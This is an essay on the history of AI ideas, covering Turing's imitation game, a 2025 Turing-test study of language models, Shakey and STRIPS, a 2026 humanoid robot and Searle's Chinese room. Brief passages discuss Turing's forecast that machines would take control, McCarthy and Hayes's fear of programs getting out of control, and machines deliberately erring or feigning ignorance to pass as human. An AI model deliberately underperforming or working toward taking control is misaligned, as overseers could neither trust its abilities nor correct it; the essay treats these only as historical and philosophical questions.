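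The first version of the game has no machine. An interrogator, alone in a room, questions a man and a woman elsewhere, known only as X and Y, and must decide which is which. The answers are typewritten so that the players' voices don't identify them. The man tries to pass as the woman, and may claim that his longest strands of hair are nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the real woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

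Next, a computer takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He is vague about what the computer should imitate. At first it seems that the computer must pass as a woman, as the man did. Some pages later, a man plays the other witness, and the computer presumably has to pass as a man or simply as a person. In most later experiments, both witnesses try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

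Turing deliberately left out the body because he wanted to draw a sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, the material of Čapek's robots. The interrogator in his test therefore may not see, touch or hear the witnesses, who can brag about their strength or beauty but can't be asked to prove it. A machine that can explain how to fold a shirt never has to do it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later proposed a "Total Turing Test", which requires the machine to have a body.

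Turing allowed only digital computers to play the imitation game. He argued that this was not restrictive, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, given the right program. Nobody has to build a new machine for each task. What the computer is made of does not matter either. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage planned a general-purpose computer that would have run on wheels and cards, which persuaded Turing that electricity could not be essential, even though brains and modern computers both use it.

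Turing admitted that the game might be too hard on machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a computer might likewise fail because it thinks very differently from us. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. On this view, success is evidence of thinking, but a machine that fails may still think. Turing also said that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, which would hide one of its strengths. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by a hundred, though Turing does not comment on the slip.

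The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a different objection in 1949. He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person, and we do not apply that standard to each other. An examiner asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a poem or has only memorised phrases, and Turing imagined a machine defending its choice of "a summer's day" in such an oral exam. He agreed that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but he did not think we must solve the mystery before we can decide whether a machine thinks.

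### Forecasts, and how to teach the machine

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. This was a forecast, though people often treat the remaining 30 per cent as the pass mark. His standard was how the machine compared with the man in the original game. On BBC radio in 1952, he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. In the same broadcast, he declined to define thinking and said he did not see why everyone needed to agree on a definition.

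Turing estimated that the program would need a billion binary digits of storage, half of what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would take up. He believed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions, which a machine could do without if it only had to converse. He calculated that sixty programmers might write the program in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it.

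Turing's child machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, so it could not be asked to fill the coal scuttle. He thought it could not go to school either, because the other children would make fun of it. The missing parts did not worry him much, because Helen Keller, deaf and blind since infancy, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He had moved away from his worry of 1948 that language depends too much on the senses. But Keller is a weaker example than he needed, because she still had a body that could touch, taste and move. Her teacher spelled words into her hand, and Keller grasped what "water" meant while water from a pump ran over the other one.

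Turing had tried teaching a simple machine by reward and punishment, with modest success. Rewards made the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. These signals carry very little information, so he wanted to add a language in which the teacher could give orders. In one design, the machine automatically carries out any command that it classes as well established. If it also classes as well established that everything its teacher says is true, and the teacher tells it to do its homework, it starts the homework. The teacher thus supplies the goals. Without limbs, the machine can only obey rather intellectual orders, such as an instruction to apply a particular rule of logic next. Turing expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil, which is also true of the people who train neural networks today.

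At the end of the paper, Turing wrote that researchers could start with something abstract like chess, or they could give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought they should try both.

### Machines that take control

The machine in the imitation game affects the world only by changing what the interrogator believes. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing supposed that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), though he said little about how.

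Turing comes closest to explaining how machines would take control when he refers to Butler. A writer in Butler's novel warns that people already spend their lives feeding and mending machines and could not survive without them. Such machines need no weapons, because their owners cannot do without them. The engineer in *A Logic Named Joe* laughs at the idea of shutting down the tank for the same reason. But Turing's argument has a gap, because machines that are cleverer than people and converse with each other still cannot take charge of anything unless people depend on them or give them something to operate.

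In a BBC broadcast that May, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. The pig or the rat might also surpass us one day, he said, but the danger from machines was closer and would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, if it came at all. He set no limit on which human characteristics a machine might imitate, but he hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, because he thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

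In *Mocking AI Panic*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot reads these remarks as poking fun at people who feared runaway machines, with some common sense mixed in. The pig and the rat are certainly a joke, but Turing also told his listeners that the prospect could reasonably make them anxious, so the remarks can be both a joke and a forecast.

### Playing the game with language models

Turing thought that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Jones and Bergen did it a quarter of a century after that and released their first results in 2025 (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played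 eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person.

All the language models knew that they were in a Turing test and had the task of convincing the interrogator that they were human. Some also had instructions to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without a persona. In 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human this often:

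| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that interrogators could not tell from a person would score 50 per cent, but so would any machine if the interrogators were guessing. They could usually tell ELIZA from a person, so they were paying attention. Nearly three times out of four, they judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than the real person, to be the human. Turing's forecast was easier to meet. GPT-4.5 met it even without a persona, because interrogators were right only 64 per cent of the time, and among the Prolific participants ELIZA missed it by just three points. But Turing was much too optimistic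 about storage. LLaMa-3.1's 405 billion adjustable values take up several thousand times the billion binary digits he allowed.

The median five-minute game contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study of 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA both scored about ten percentage points lower than they had among Prolific participants in the shorter games, but interrogators still did no better than chance at telling GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1 from a person.

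### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Critics have long complained that the game measures how human a machine seems, not how intelligent it is, and the results give them good evidence. A paragraph about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's score, though it is unlikely to have made the model twice as intelligent. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Bergen himself says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

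Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain a machine's success. In the three-party game the machine competes directly with a real person, so it has to seem more human than about half the people it meets. They argue that a superficial trick isn't enough to win, although a crude slip can lose the game. This is not quite convincing, because if interrogators decide mostly by style, a machine with the right style can win on style alone. Jones and Bergen also acknowledge that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a shy nineteen-year-old.

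Turing's comparison of the game to an oral exam is a better reply. The interrogator may ask about anything and follow up any answer, so a machine that only imitates a human manner should fail under persistent questioning. That defends the game as Turing imagined it, but these interrogators mostly did not press for answers. Jones and Bergen suggest using experts, longer sessions and rewards for correct answers. Any of these would make the game a better test of reasoning, but harder questions would also let interrogators identify a machine because it answers too well. To win, a model that could answer every question in number theory would have to pretend to be stuck on some.

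## Shakey and the reasoning programs, 1958–1976

Turing's game tests a machine's answers but doesn't specify how its program should produce them. John McCarthy proposed a way in "Programs with Common Sense", a paper he presented at a symposium in England in 1958. His program, the Advice Taker, would store facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it can deduce enough of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

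McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program starts from the facts that its user is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around a home and drive around a county. Given the goal of being at the airport, it deduces that the user should walk to the car and then drive, and this instruction is the last line of a proof. People could make the program more capable just by adding a sentence, without knowing how the rest of it worked.

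The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was at the symposium, said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", a publication that I. J. Good had recently proposed. He also complained that McCarthy took some philosophical views for granted, and McCarthy replied eleven years later.

### Intelligence as a model of the world

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out four conditions for calling something intelligent. It must have an adequate model of the world, including mathematics and its own goals. It must be clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model. It must be able to get more information from outside when it needs to, and it must be able to act on the outside world as far as its goals require and its body allows.

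The fourth condition requires very little action. A machine with arms and a machine with only a teletype, a kind of remote typewriter, could be equally intelligent as long as each did what it could. McCarthy and Hayes accepted that a machine would be intelligent if it could pass as a human to a sophisticated observer for half an hour, but they thought this test was a poor target for research because people would waste effort on imitating human mannerisms. They preferred to define intelligence by what goes on inside the machine, and admitted the risk that "we may only think we use facts".

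McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The "epistemological" part is a description of the world from which the solution to a problem follows, and the "heuristic" part is the mechanism that finds the solution. In chess, the rules and the position on the board belong to the epistemological part, and the search for a good move belongs to the heuristic part. They complained that nearly all research so far had gone into the heuristic part.

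McCarthy and Hayes also sketched a "reasoning program", which might have television cameras and artificial arms as well as teletypes. An experimenter gives the program a goal, and it looks for a strategy that it can prove will achieve the goal, then carries out that strategy. They considered the alternative of evolving programs by simulated natural selection dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand it might get out of control. Neural network training is a different method, but it also produces programs that their designers do not understand.

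Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University made a bolder claim in a lecture in October 1975, which they published the next year. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* defines a "physical symbol system" as a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and can create, change and copy those expressions. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent.

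They used "general intelligent action" to mean action of the same scope as a human being's. In any real situation, a system capable of it can behave in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. This covers folding a shirt as much as proving a theorem. They also defined symbols partly in terms of action. An expression stands for an object only if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. But their evidence came mostly from programs that proved theorems and played games, and from experiments on people solving puzzles.

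Newell and Simon stressed that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which is still useful even though germs don't cause every disease. The comparison fits poorly with their claim that a symbol system is necessary for intelligence, since a single intelligent machine that is not a symbol system would refute that claim.

### Shakey's body and its description of the world

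By then, researchers had connected a reasoning program to a body. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on a robot called Shakey from 1966 to 1972. SRI's proposal had offered its sponsors automata for reconnaissance, but according to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Charles Rosen, who drove the project, wanted a test bed to combine all the branches of AI in one system.

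*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the technical reports of the team that built Shakey. The robot was an electronics rack on a wheeled platform three feet long and two feet wide, with a television camera and a range-finder on top and wire "cat-whiskers" around the edge to detect collisions. It had no arm, because the team wanted to study planning rather than mechanical engineering. Instead, it pushed things with a bar. The computer was too big to ride on the robot and controlled it by radio. From 1971 this computer was a PDP-10 with about seven million bits of main memory, less than a hundredth of the storage that Turing had thought a conversing machine would need.

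The computer described Shakey's surroundings in 170 logical statements. One gave the room Shakey was in, another gave the width of a doorway, and others listed which boxes it could push. Some recorded the possible error in the robot's estimated position. That error grew with every movement, and when it passed a limit, a routine took a picture of a nearby corner or doorjamb and used it to correct the estimate.

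Two layers of ready-made actions lay between this description and the motors. The lower layer had commands such as "roll forward three feet" or "tilt the head". The upper layer had routines for larger jobs, each a list of conditions paired with actions. The routine for going into the next room was roughly this: if Shakey is already there, stop; if it is in front of the open door, go through; if it is only near the open door, line up with it; if it is near the door but it is unknown whether the door is open, take a picture; otherwise, drive towards the door. The program carried out the first action whose condition was true, then checked the list again. If Shakey drifted off course, the routine therefore lined it up again without any special instructions for drifting, and a counter limited the number of attempts.

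### A plan to fetch a box

A program called STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, put these routines in order. In an example from the SRI reports, Shakey is in room R1 and a box is in room R2. Door D1 connects the two rooms, and another door leads from R2 to R3. The goal is to have a box in R1.

STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true, and fails. It then looks for an action that would add the missing fact, and finds that pushing a box through a door into R1 would do so. That action has preconditions: the box and the robot must be in the same room, and a door must connect that room to R1. The box is in R2 and D1 leads to R1, so the only missing fact is that the robot is in R2. STRIPS makes this its new goal and finds that going through D1 would achieve it. Everything that action requires is already true, so the search is over and the plan has two steps:

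| Action | Must be true first | Deletes from the model | Adds to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through D1 from R1 to R2 | Robot is in R1; D1 connects R1 to R2 | Robot is in R1 | Robot is in R2 |
| Push the box through D1 from R2 to R1 | Box is in R2; robot is in R2; D1 connects R2 to R1 | Robot is in R2; box is in R2 | Robot is in R1; box is in R1 |

The model lists door D1 only as connecting room R1 to room R2, so it also needs a rule that every door connects its two rooms in both directions. Without this rule, STRIPS could prove that Shakey can get into R2 but not that it can come back with the box.

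All of this happens before the robot moves. The plan is a proof that the box will end up in R1, assuming the model is correct and each action has the effects listed in its description.

### When the plan went wrong

The assumption often failed, so the SRI team used another program, PLANEX, to carry out plans. After every action, PLANEX compared the plan with the current model and looked for the latest step in the plan whose requirements were all met. It could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that had become unnecessary by chance. If no step had its requirements met, PLANEX called STRIPS again.

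In one experiment, a researcher typed an instruction in English telling Shakey to block a doorway with box 2. STRIPS produced a five-step plan that led through a room whose contents were not in the model. The researchers then put a box in front of the door Shakey was supposed to use to leave that room. A picture showed that the way was blocked, and a vision routine measured the obstacle, named it BOX3 and entered it in the model as something Shakey could push, an assumption the team called perhaps optimistic. STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with blanks for the names of rooms and doors, and PLANEX found that it still worked with a different room in the middle. Shakey took the detour and blocked the doorway. When the team next asked Shakey to clear the door behind BOX3, STRIPS reused the first four steps of the old plan.

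Bill Gates, who visited the laboratory as a high-school junior in 1971, recalled decades later that Shakey had moved things around so that it could go up a ramp. Peter Hart, one of Shakey's builders, regards error recovery as critically important because a robot may find that someone has blocked a door, a problem that never arises for a planner that only prints out its answer. Edward Feigenbaum thought SRI was a decade or two ahead of its time in joining AI to a robot, according to Kuipers and colleagues. In 1993, a Japanese company showed him a large humanoid that could climb stairs but had no problem-solving program.

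### Painted blocks and plain floors

Shakey's success depended on rooms that its builders had prepared for it. The rooms, about half a dozen in all, contained only large, flat-sided blocks and wedges, which the team painted red, grey or white. They avoided black because it reflected too little light for the range-finder, though it would have given the camera better contrast. Even lighting and pale walls almost eliminated shadows, and a dark strip along the bottom of each wall showed the program where the floor ended. The routine that checked for a clear path still mistook the texture of the floor tiles for obstacles when the team first ran it.

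Shakey was also slow. Moravec writes in *Robot* (1998) that on a very good day it could, over several hours, make and carry out a plan for pushing blocks around. Feigenbaum doubts that it ever covered a kilometre in total.

### The forecasts

The people who made such programs expected them to improve quickly. In 1958, Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 came about thirty years late. Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He distinguished this from the work it would be profitable to give them, and thought people would keep their advantage longest in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings. His view of those jobs has held up much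 better than his twenty-year forecast, since even in 2026 no robot can do every kind of manual work.

The most famous forecast of the period comes from a November 1970 story in *Life* magazine about Shakey, which it called the "first electronic person". The reporter, Brad Darrach, quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Minsky insisted that Darrach had misquoted him, so the quotation is better evidence of what *Life*'s readers learned to expect than of what Minsky believed. His 1967 textbook is a safer source for his views, but its forecast was still bold. He wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

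### Why the approach stalled

The logic already presented one obstacle, because a program that reasons about an action has to work out both what the action changes and what stays the same. When McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add an assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. If there are *m* changeable facts and *n* actions, a programmer may have to write as many as *m* × *n* statements of this kind, or 500 for fifty facts and ten actions. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem.

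STRIPS avoids writing those statements by assuming that whatever an action does not delete remains true. This saves work, but somebody has to foresee every effect. If a cup were standing on the box in the example above, the model would still place the cup in R2 after the box had left. Shakey's builders had the same problem with statements that depend on other statements. When the robot moves, its location changes, and "Shakey is next to box 1" may no longer be true. In their solution, which Nilsson reprints, each action updated only a set of basic facts, and every other statement was stored with a list of the basic facts it relied on. When the program fetched such a statement, it checked the list and discarded the statement if any of those facts had been deleted.

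That worked for a few rooms of blocks. Logicians later found compact ways to state that most things stay the same, but a program must still pick out the few relevant facts from thousands. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this problem in 1984 with a story about robots that have to rescue a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The second is designed to work out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still deducing irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

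Searching for plans also took a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion sequences of ten. Working backwards from the goal, as STRIPS does, rules out most of these, but the number left still grows very fast as tasks get longer.

Perception was harder than anyone at SRI had expected. The team had planned to use existing computer vision methods but found hardly any. It concluded in its reports that the project had taken only a very small first step towards a general ability to see. A reasoning program can be no better than its description of the world, and nobody could supply that description outside the painted rooms. Rodney Brooks later argued that robots should do without such a description.

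The project ended in 1972, when its military sponsor moved its money from robots to speech recognition and programs containing expert knowledge. The next year, the British government's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, which attacked work of the same kind. Lighthill was content with practical automation and with computer models of the brain, but he saw little value in the work meant to connect them, above all building general-purpose robots. He wrote that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program must search.

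McCarthy answered that Lighthill had left out the main subject of AI, which was how to represent and solve problems, whether or not the results help industry or explain the brain. He said researchers had known about the explosion of possibilities from the start, and much of their work was about controlling it. Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, could point to Freddy, a robot that picked the parts of a toy car out of a heap and put them together. These replies show that Lighthill drew the boundaries of the field badly, but they do not rebut his complaint about broken promises. British funding for AI shrank to a few universities.

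### HomeBody, 2026

In September 2026, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presented a robot system with a layout similar to Shakey's. The system, from Stanford and the California Institute of Technology, connects a humanoid robot to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images. The robot, a Unitree G1 about 1.3 metres tall, was tested in a kitchen it had never been in. It first explored the room, with Astra choosing where it should go and look. Astra then used the recordings to build a three-dimensional simulation of the kitchen, which serves as the robot's memory of things it can no longer see.

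The researchers then asked the robot to gather the coffee bags on the kitchen island and throw away the cartons of milk and juice that had gone bad. In a second task, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. The medicine was out of sight, but Astra located the right drawer from stored images, and the robot pulled it open by hooking the handle and walking backwards.

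| Part of the system | Shakey | HomeBody |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Television camera, range-finder, whiskers | Phone camera, depth camera, laser scanner |
| Description of the world | 170 logical statements | Simulated kitchen and stored images |
| Choice of actions | STRIPS | GPT-6 Astra |
| Response to failure | Routines retry, then PLANEX or STRIPS changes the plan | Skills retry, then Astra changes the plan |
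| Ready-made actions | Routines such as pushing a box or going through a door | Five skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, pick from a drawer |

Astra replaces both Shakey's planner and the program that supervised it. It also does work once done by SRI's researchers, who typed in most of Shakey's description of the world, along with the preconditions and effects of every action. Language models have been used as planners before. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps for a robot. STRIPS proved that its plan would succeed if Shakey's model was right and its actions worked as described. Astra's choices come with no such proof and are only likely to be good.

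Astra only weakly supports Newell and Simon's claim. It runs on digital computers, which are symbol systems, but their claim was also about how an intelligent machine is organised, and a neural network does not store its knowledge as expressions that a programmer could read. HomeBody as a whole supports the claim a little better, since Astra issues its decisions as calls to named skills.

The frame problem also persists in practice. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which Astra controlled a different robot in a simulated apartment, using only the robot's cameras and joint sensors. Astra attended to the object in hand and lost track of the rest of the home, including the robot's own arm and things it had already changed. HomeBody's stored model of the room may help with this, but two tasks in one laboratory kitchen are too few to tell.

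Berliner Zeitung reports further limits that the researchers acknowledge. The robot stands still between actions while Astra, which runs in a distant data centre, works out the next one. The motors in its fingers overheat with long use, and building the simulated kitchen takes time and money. Most of the videos are sped up, at one point by a factor of 14.

These delays are a good reason to leave the details of movement to separate skills, as SRI did. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra had to guide a simulated humanoid through a thirty-second run. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging about forty seconds each, for a total of nearly three hours. The researchers paused the simulation during each call, but a real robot can't be paused in mid-stride.

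## Searle's definition of strong AI, 1980

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle defined "strong AI" as the claims that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that its program therefore explains how people understand. Newell and Simon held that computers can understand in exactly the sense that people do. Searle liked the straightforwardness of their claim and set out to refute it. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely, and he had no objection to this view. In his usage, "strong" and "weak" describe what people claim about a program, so supporters of either view could use the same program.

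Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants can answer that he didn't, as a person would.

### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify each symbol by its shape alone. A third batch comes with rules for which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and his replies answers.

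In time his answers in Chinese become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories, while the Chinese ones are meaningless symbols to him. He has everything that a program could give a computer, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running the program. He writes that the example also suggests, but does not demonstrate, that programs are irrelevant to human understanding.

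The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a 1984 version of the argument with three premises. The first is that programs are purely formal, meaning that they work on symbols by shape. The second is that human minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. The third is that handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning. The conclusion is that a program alone is not enough for a mind. The argument depends most on the third premise, which the Chinese room thought experiment is meant to support.

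Critics also attack the premise that programs are purely formal. A program does nothing until it runs, and a running computer is a physical machine in which one state causes the next. David Chalmers parodied the argument with a recipe: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot produce a cake. Searle's defence was that someone could run the same program on water pipes and valves, and that these plainly understand nothing. This relies on the intuition that pipes and valves don't understand, which may be no more trustworthy than our intuitions about the room.

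According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Ned Block and David Cole responded that the memorised program might be a second mind in the same head. Searle has shown that the man does not understand Chinese, but he needs a further argument to show that nothing else does.

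### Cameras and limbs

In the "robot reply", which Searle heard at Yale, the computer controls a robot that sees through a television camera, walks about, hammers nails, eats and drinks. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or tasted one. A robot that could find hamburgers and pick them up might attach a meaning to the word in much the same way.

Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI. By adding causal relations with the outside world, they concede that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the arms and legs, but nobody has told him this. He follows the rules as before, and the camera only gives him more symbols to sort. If somebody had first replaced every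 word in Shakey's 170 statements with a number, a clerk could have run Shakey in the same way without ever learning that there was a box.

Jerry Fodor answered in 1980 that Searle had tested only one kind of link between symbols and the world, a man sitting in the robot's head. That link may well be the wrong kind, he argued, but others might work, though he admitted that nobody knew what the right one was. In one family of theories philosophers have since proposed, an internal state is about kiwis if kiwis cause it in an appropriate way. Fred Dretske added that natural selection or learning must have given the state the function of indicating kiwis. A machine that learns might meet this condition, unlike an adding machine.

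Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then went out and acted among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That is surely true, but Searle could reply that he would learn this because he has a human brain, which the robot lacks.

Georges Rey's combination of the robot and systems replies is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his notebooks. Nobody would convict Searle of the killings, because he is not the one acting. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might describe an old friend, while Searle, asked in English, would describe four walls. His ignorance is therefore poor evidence about what the robot understands. Memorising the rules doesn't help his argument either, because the robot's camera and legs remain outside his head.

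This removes Searle's reason for denying that the robot understands, but gives no reason to think it does. Stevan Harnad, who agrees that symbols need a connection to sensing and moving, argued in 2012 that even such a robot might lack the feeling of understanding. If understanding requires that feeling, nothing the robot did could prove that it understands. Even a successful robot reply would not save strong AI as Searle defined it, because the understanding would come from the program together with its connections to the world. Roboticists later argued separately that intelligence cannot develop without a body.

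### A mind without power, and power without a mind

Strong AI in Searle's sense implies nothing about what a machine can do. Colossus's missiles, for example, would be just as deadly if Colossus did not understand the word "missile". Searle granted that a robot might behave just like a person over a wide range of situations, and that people would reasonably credit it with a mind until they learned it was running a program.

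Having a mind does not give a machine any power to act on the world. Schank's program could only answer a few questions about restaurants, but it would have been strong AI if it had really understood its story. A computer with the right program would also be strong AI, even if it had no screen, network or motors. John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought this absurd, but if McCarthy was right, a device can have one feature of a mind even though it only switches the heating on and off.

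Searle compared simulated understanding to a simulated fire, which does not burn down the neighbourhood. The comparison is misleading about action, because a program with access to a bank account can pay the rent when told to, even if it only simulates understanding the order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for anyone who separates understanding from behaviour this sharply. Evolution selects for what animals do. If creatures without understanding could do all the same things, evolution could not have favoured the ones that understood, so it is puzzling that anyone understands anything. One possible answer is that understanding was the means available to animals made of cells, even if a machine could produce the same behaviour without it.

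### How "strong AI" came to mean a capable machine

By 2000 the meaning of "strong AI" was already changing. In an online introduction, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosopher Jack Copeland used the term for research that aims to build machines whose overall intellectual ability is indistinguishable from a human being's. He credited Searle with the term, although Searle had used it for a thesis about minds and had not specified a level of ability.

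The meaning of "weak AI" also changed. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defined weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the hypothesis that such machines would actually be thinking. Strong AI still concerned real minds, as it had for Searle, but weak AI, which he had used to mean computers as a research tool, became a prediction about what machines could do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction, and it separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether they can reach the human level. Tyler's undated essay *Against Strong AI* attributes the "act as though they think" version to Searle himself, and advises people to avoid the term "strong AI".

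Ray Kurzweil had certainly encountered the original meaning, since he published a chapter attacking the Chinese room in 2002, three years before he used "strong AI" in its looser sense. In the 2020 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig wrote that the definition had shifted over time to mean human-level or general AI.

The wording probably encouraged this, because "strong" sounds like it describes a machine that can do a lot. As a result, one person can say that strong AI is nearly here and another that no program could ever amount to it, and both can be right because they mean different things by the term.

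### Do language models understand?

Searle assumed a program that could answer like a native speaker. Large language models come close to this, except that their rules came from training and nobody wrote them down. Success in Turing's imitation game does not count against Searle's argument, because he had already assumed that a program could succeed. Researchers disagree about what to conclude, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers both the sceptical case and the replies to it.

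Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the sceptical side in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a particular occasion. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and announces that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else hears a true sentence, but most of us would judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. A language model, they argue, has no such intention, so nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about. Its output is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out words. Readers supply a meaning, and can learn something true by doing so.

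One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers, or vector, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only where the word enters the network, because later layers alter the vector according to the surrounding words. By the time the model produces its next word, it may well represent the two bats differently. That would remove one reason for thinking that a model cannot tell them apart, though it would not amount to an intention.

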